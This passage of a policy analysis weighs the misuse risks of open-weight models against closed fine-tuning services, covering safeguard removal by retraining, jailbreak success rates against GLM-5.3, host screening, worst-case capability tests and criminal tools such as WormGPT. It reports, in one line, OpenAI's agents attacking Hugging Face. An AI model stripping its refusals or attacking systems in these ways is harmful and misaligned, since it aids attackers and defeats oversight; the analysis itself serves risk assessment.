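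Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to use the strongest open-weight models on their own machines. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion weights, which take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 14 chips. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce that to four. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token, which saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all of them.

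Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year or less. An attacker with only a home computer could therefore wait up to a year for a model that capable, while one who rents a cluster could wait a few months.

Skill is becoming less of an obstacle to retraining models. Thinking Machines asked Inkling to fine-tune itself so that it would never use the letter "e". The model wrote the training job, made the data, ran the job through Tinker and tested the result. Training a model to stop refusing requests is a different goal, but the steps are much the same. Many attackers don't need to train anything, because according to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed are already available for download.

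Attackers may not need to retrain an open-weight model to get harmful help from it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other testers have reported similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, that model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build an attack when the task lacked an obviously criminal purpose. In SaferAI's evaluation, it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

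For an attacker, the main disadvantage of using a closed model is that the provider monitors it. A fraudster who only wants persuasive messages has little reason to accept that monitoring, since a modest open-weight model can write them. A hacker who needs abilities that only a top closed model has might risk being detected, especially when using a stolen account.

### What the hosts of open-weight models check

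A host runs the training, so it could use most of the checks available to a closed provider, such as screening the data, auditing the tuned model and banning customers who misbehave. It isn't clear how much of this the main hosts do.

Thinking Machines Lab describes Tinker's security mainly as protection for its customers. A company can limit which employees see its data, require single sign-on, keep an audit log and connect over a private network. If the customer is a hospital, these features protect its records from outsiders, and the log could help it investigate an employee. The features don't stop a customer from deliberately training a harmful model. The lab's promise not to train on customers' content leaves open whether it inspects that content for abuse.

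Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers a similar arrangement, in which customers write the training procedure, Together runs the hardware, and the customer owns the resulting model. Together also sells ready-made supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Its description of the service covers performance and cost. We can't tell from it whether Together screens training data or tests the finished models, since Together could check for harmful use and still let customers own their models.

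Buyers and regulators would learn little from a host's terms of service alone, because a rule against illegal use only lets the host close an account once it knows about the abuse. They would learn more if the host published how many fine-tuning jobs it screened, how many it stopped, and whether customers could download a model before it was tested.

These checks matter more because hosts can offer new models quickly. Tinker has offered several open-weight models on the day of their release, so an attacker needn't wait for hobbyists to work out how to run a huge new model at home. If the large hosts checked customers' jobs, anyone without a cluster would find it harder to retrain the strongest open-weight models. Attackers could still rent computing power and run the training themselves, but they would need more skill and money.

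### Training an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible

Most published estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models compare the models as their developers released them. A determined attacker could retrain an open-weight model specifically for hacking or biology, which might close part of the gap.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable retraining could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

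The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a better test than measuring how often a released model refuses, because it covers what an attacker could add as well as remove. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and an outsider with different data or more time might have done better. The reassurance is also out of date, because GLM-5.2 alone matches closed models much newer than o3.

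Neither of the government comparisons from July 2026 repeated the exercise. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. There seems to be no public test of this kind for the strongest open-weight models of 2026. This is a serious gap, because a closed provider would learn much more from a comparison with a retrained GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro than with the versions on the benchmark charts.

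### Documented misuse

Criminals have used modified open-weight models, and the clearest harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material.

Criminals can also buy text services. In 2023 the security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a criminal forum. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an older open-weight model, and its seller claimed to have trained it on material about malware. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined later services that used the WormGPT name. One appeared to run on the open-weight model Mixtral and another on xAI's closed model Grok, which the service's operator had steered with written instructions. Evidently some criminals still see value in a closed model when they can misuse it without training it.

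State-linked hackers have used closed models too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which the attackers used Claude for almost all the work. It also describes reported attacks on several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. The report does not connect either campaign with fine-tuning.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone causing harm with a model they had tuned through a closed provider's service. This is some evidence that criminals do not strongly prefer this method. Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few cents, could remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so if criminals did strongly prefer it, at least one case would probably have become public by now. They may have found it easier to write a deceptive prompt or download an altered model.

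But the lack of reported cases doesn't show that the route is safe. The victim of a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it. Only the provider can link a tuned model to an attack, and it may miss the connection or decide not to publish it. Restrictions may also have deterred people, which would partly explain the lack of cases. And most of the services' history involves models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the absence of known misuse with GPT-3.5 Turbo is poor evidence about a future service for a flagship model.

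### What a lead of a few months is worth

Supporters of restrictions reply that even a temporary advantage can be valuable. If the strongest closed models cross a danger threshold first, keeping attackers away from them gives everyone else time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

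Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best example of how limits on a closed model can give defenders time. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills, came out about five months after Mythos was announced. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its policy as a success, and vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found. Still, defenders wouldn't have had this head start if the weights had been public from the first day.

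The advantage was less exclusive than Anthropic had hoped. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still filter its answers and ban users, which nobody could do for every copy of GLM-5.3.

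A delay of a few months helps only if people use the time to improve their defences. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Faster updates would protect users from such attacks whichever model the attacker used. In other fields, a few months may be too short. A company can often repair software in days or weeks, but developing a vaccine or replacing old equipment in a power station takes much longer.

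Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay was worth as much as its supporters thought. In early autumn 2026 he argued that the world would have been more or less "fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, because little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it and wondered whether "fine" was the right word. He noted that a hacker who finds a flaw must still complete several steps before doing any damage.

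Black October doesn't settle the dispute, because a surge in disclosed flaws could mean that attackers have become more dangerous, that defenders are finding problems faster, or both. Open-weight models also help defenders. According to The Decoder, the model-sharing site Hugging Face used them to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

The reply supports restrictions on fine-tuning services that change as open-weight models improve. Before offering a closed model, the provider could remove the refusals from both that model and the best open-weight one, train both in the dangerous skill, and compare the results. If the closed model were clearly ahead, strict vetting of customers would keep attackers from a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. Otherwise, vetting would mainly inconvenience honest customers, although audits would still protect those who had accidentally weakened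 their models' safeguards. The provider would need to repeat the comparison after each major open-weight release.

FAR.AI would object to using this comparison alone, because it measures how much danger a model adds, not whether the total is acceptable. Each company could justify its next release by pointing to a rival's last one. For example, a closed provider could cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai could justify by citing earlier closed models. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would prevent this, but a company that was the only one to follow it would lose customers while the rival model remained available.
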